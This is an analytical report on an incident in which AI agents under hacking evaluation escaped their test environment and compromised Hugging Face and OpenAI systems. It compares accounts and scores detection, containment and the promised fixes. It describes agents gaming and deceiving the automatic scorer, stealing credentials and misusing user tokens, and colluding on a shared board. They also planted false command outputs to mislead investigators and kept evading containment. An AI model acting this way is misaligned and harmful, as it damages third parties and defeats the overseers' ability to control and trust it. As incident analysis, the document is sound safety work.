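The agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. The hourly rate ranged from 47 on Friday to 320 on Saturday. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the campaign lasted four and a half days, but the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half.

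About two thirds of the actions happened on Saturday and Sunday, when the alerts did not bring anyone in. Several of Hugging Face's security systems had detected something, but none of the alerts had a high enough priority. Recorded Future and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* both report that an AI system had already connected the separate signals, but that the result did not reach the on-call team. noze instead reports that nobody connected the signals during the attack. If Recorded Future and Tech Trenches are right, Hugging Face's systems detected the attack but failed to page the on-call team. Hugging Face would need to publish the time of the first combined signal before anyone could score detection and paging separately.

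Faster paging would have helped a great deal on Saturday. The agents ran their first command at 16:07, and by 22:43 they had a credential with administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines that run services together. A responder who arrived within an hour would have faced a few compromised workers. By Monday, the agents had been administrators for more than a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. SANS adds that many early probes were too minor to trigger a page on their own, so the new rule will help only if the system combines them first. SANS also recommends canaries, such as fake credentials and machines.

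The 17,600 actions are a partial count of what the agents attempted, because Hugging Face recovered them from the logs of a single outside machine that the agents had used. Most of the attempts failed, so the figure is not a score for "actions before containment". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the company's cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. Nobody has published a count of successful actions.

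SANS reports that Hugging Face recovered by rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because its staff could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real malware. The SANS author helped write a post-mortem of the incident that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the first theft. That was faster than the 70-day median in Manifold's ledger, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, stopped it and published a notice. The companies connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

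### What the agents affected and what they could reach

"Five datasets" is the figure in Hugging Face's summary, and it covers only customer content. The datasets appear to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The full blast radius is much larger:

| Whose systems | What the agents affected | What they could also reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers; copied four private code repositories; took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code and internal chat | 181 devices on its private network |
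| Hugging Face users | Took 14 exposed access tokens and read some private data | Whatever those tokens allowed |
| OpenAI | Controlled Artifactory and a cluster; read 956 secrets | Whatever those secrets opened |
| A customer of the cloud company Modal | Controlled its container and used it as a base | Nothing further on Modal's platform, according to Modal |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Stored stolen data and attack files in the account | No evidence of anything further |

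OpenAI supplied most of these figures, but the count of 181 devices comes from noze. The two accounts differ on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI says agents changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal, which then disappeared without anyone merging it. Hugging Face's review, as noze summarises it, found no unauthorised changes. Both may be right if the review looked only at what remained in the repositories.

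Replacing a stolen credential makes it useless, but nothing can undo the agents' copying of private code. A score for "harmful changes reversed" would therefore have to count the copying as irreversible, even though Hugging Face's services were running normally.

The table also starts too late to include an incident on May 26, when agents in an unrelated research job used the exposed tokens of Hugging Face users to create a repository and run small programs on the site that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but it was still unauthorised use of other people's accounts, and it happened 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face about the larger incident.

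### METR's investigation: 700 agents in one incident

METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' own records and found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hugging Face had first described its intruder as a single autonomous system. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages.

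The investigators also traced how the behaviour spread. On July 8, one agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up the board. More than 50 others posted there within a few hours, and together they soon found a way to generate the answer to any ExploitGym task. Many then spent days trying to deceive the automatic scorer in case it rejected answers they had got by cheating. Another agent found the Hugging Face credentials and designed the upload that exposed the company's secrets. Hundreds of agents were using that method within hours.

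An incident count would record all of this as one event. But the number of agents matters for containment, because stopping the agent that found the credentials would have achieved little once it had shared them. OpenAI would have had to stop every agent with access to the board. METR's figure of 700 out of 1,300 can't be used to estimate how often agents do this in general. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts that focused on the incident, and it has not published the total number of agents it ran that week.

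More than 96 of those transcripts, or over 7%, contained false results that agents had planted by making one command look like another. All the cases the investigators saw were easy to spot. OpenAI, however, writes that no attempt to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The most likely explanation is that the logs accurately recorded what the agents' machines returned, but that output was false. Such a record would pass a check for tampering and still mislead an investigator, so the share of usable records for this incident is lower than the number of surviving logs suggests.

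The accounts of the motive differ too. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted the solutions to the test, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to Greenblatt, the motive that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, although some did look for solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have stopped an agent that was looking for the scorer.

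Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them. Their agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour in the attack, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. They did not examine the warnings in May and June, the damage to OpenAI's network on July 19, the safeguards or the repairs. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents cooperated but cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its own response.

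### Conflicting dates and missing figures

Some further disagreements change the scores slightly:

| Question | Accounts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| When did agents first control the outside machine? | July 9 at 04:01 (noze) or 11:34 (OpenAI) | 7 and a half hours in the length of the campaign |
| When did Hugging Face contain the attack? | July 13 (noze) or July 16 (Tech Trenches) | Three days in the time to contain |
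| When did OpenAI first contact Hugging Face? | July 16 (Willison) or July 17 (OpenAI) | None, because OpenAI was asking as a customer whether the break-in had affected it |

July 13 is a more convincing containment date than July 16, because Hugging Face recovered no actions from after July 13, and July 16 is the day it published its notice.

Several measures cannot be scored. Neither company has reported a planted-action test from before the incident, so nobody knows what share of harmful actions their monitors would normally have caught. The recurrence rate cannot be calculated without the number of runs since July 7. The harm a false stop would have done on June 27 is also unknown, which makes it harder to judge how reasonable the decision to continue was. The share of right decisions can be calculated, but three alerts are too few for the percentage to be meaningful.

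### Would the product safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI switches off several safeguards when it tests hacking skill. It argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. These three safeguards would have done quite different things.

OpenAI's misuse filters would have flagged the agents' output, but they would also have flagged an agent that stayed within its task, because ExploitGym requires working exploits. The filters therefore could not have shown which agents had left their scope. Leaving them on would have prevented the attack by blocking the whole test, which OpenAI runs without filters to find out what the model can do.

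OpenAI's products also give agents instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, these instructions and the product's harness cut the rate at which a model attacked out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. (One passage in the report credits the ChatGPT harness and another the harness of Codex, the coding agent.) Applied separately to each of the 700 agents, a hundredfold cut would leave an expected 7, and the chance of at least one would be

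1 − e⁻⁷ ≈ 99.9%

One agent might have been enough, given how fast the agents shared what they found. However, most of the 700 joined after others had shown them how. If only 10 would have started an attack without that help, the expected number of agents starting one falls to 0.1, and the chance of any attack falls to about 10%. The second calculation is probably more accurate, because METR traced the main discoveries to a few agents. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs, the original rate or the name of the model it tested. A result for GPT-5.6 Sol might not hold for the more persistent research model.

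The most relevant safeguard is automatic review, in which a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permission before the call runs. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report the false-alarm rate or the number of runs. In a product, the reviewer can ask the user about a doubtful call, but an unattended test has no user to ask. The records also cannot show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, and these agents had already found a second way onto the internet when OpenAI closed the first.

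OpenAI separately claims that the monitor now reading its agents' reasoning during tests would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, that is, by 04:38 on July 10 at the latest. This is plausible, because by then the agents had been on the internet for more than two days and were discussing their plans openly on the board. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the claim has the same weakness as the replay discussed in the section on detection.

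The new monitor would likely have detected the agents in time, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented the attack. An earlier alert would have changed the outcome only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and on June 27 staff investigated a correct alert and let the run continue. No outsider has checked this, because METR's agreement excluded the question.

### OpenAI's corrective plan

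The report promises changes in four areas: security, monitoring, the training of models, and incident response. These bear most directly on the intervals above:

| Change | Status in August 2026 | When it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tests get no path to the open internet, directly or through another service | Being introduced | July 8, when agents went through the rebuilt Artifactory |
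| Monitors read the reasoning and tool calls of all agents that have tools | Expanding | May 26, when the first agents got out |
| The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Announced as current practice | June 27, when the run continued |
| A test ends automatically if nobody answers the page | In development | Nights and weekends |
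| One tool can stop every test of a given type | In development | July 19, when stopping began after 5 and a half hours |
| Written rules say who may order a pause and approve a restart | Planned | July 7, when testing resumed |

The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable, because it makes pausing the default. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the agents were using Artifactory in a way nobody intended. They could not have called the alert false, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test, 22 days before OpenAI did. However, the rule covers only alerts with the highest rating, and OpenAI gave that rating to neither of the October cases described earlier.

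OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something. If staff took another 30 minutes to decide, the pause could come an hour after the finding. At Saturday's average rate, the agents would have made about 320 attempts in that time. An hour is a large improvement on 11 days, but a test with access to real systems would still need limits that act before the call.

OpenAI's plan would settle who approves a restart, but it sets no test that an agent or a rebuilt service has to pass first. On July 7, such a test might have included closely monitoring Artifactory's outgoing connections for the first few hundred runs. The agents' first successful connection went to a public bug-tracking page, which no package service needs to visit.

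The plan also omits one of the causes that OpenAI identified. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym was still disabled when OpenAI described its response, but other tests and training runs can contain impossible tasks too. The first message on the board in May came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not get. Checking that each task has a solution within the permitted limits would take little work compared with the new monitoring, and fewer agents would then have a reason to look for a way around those limits.
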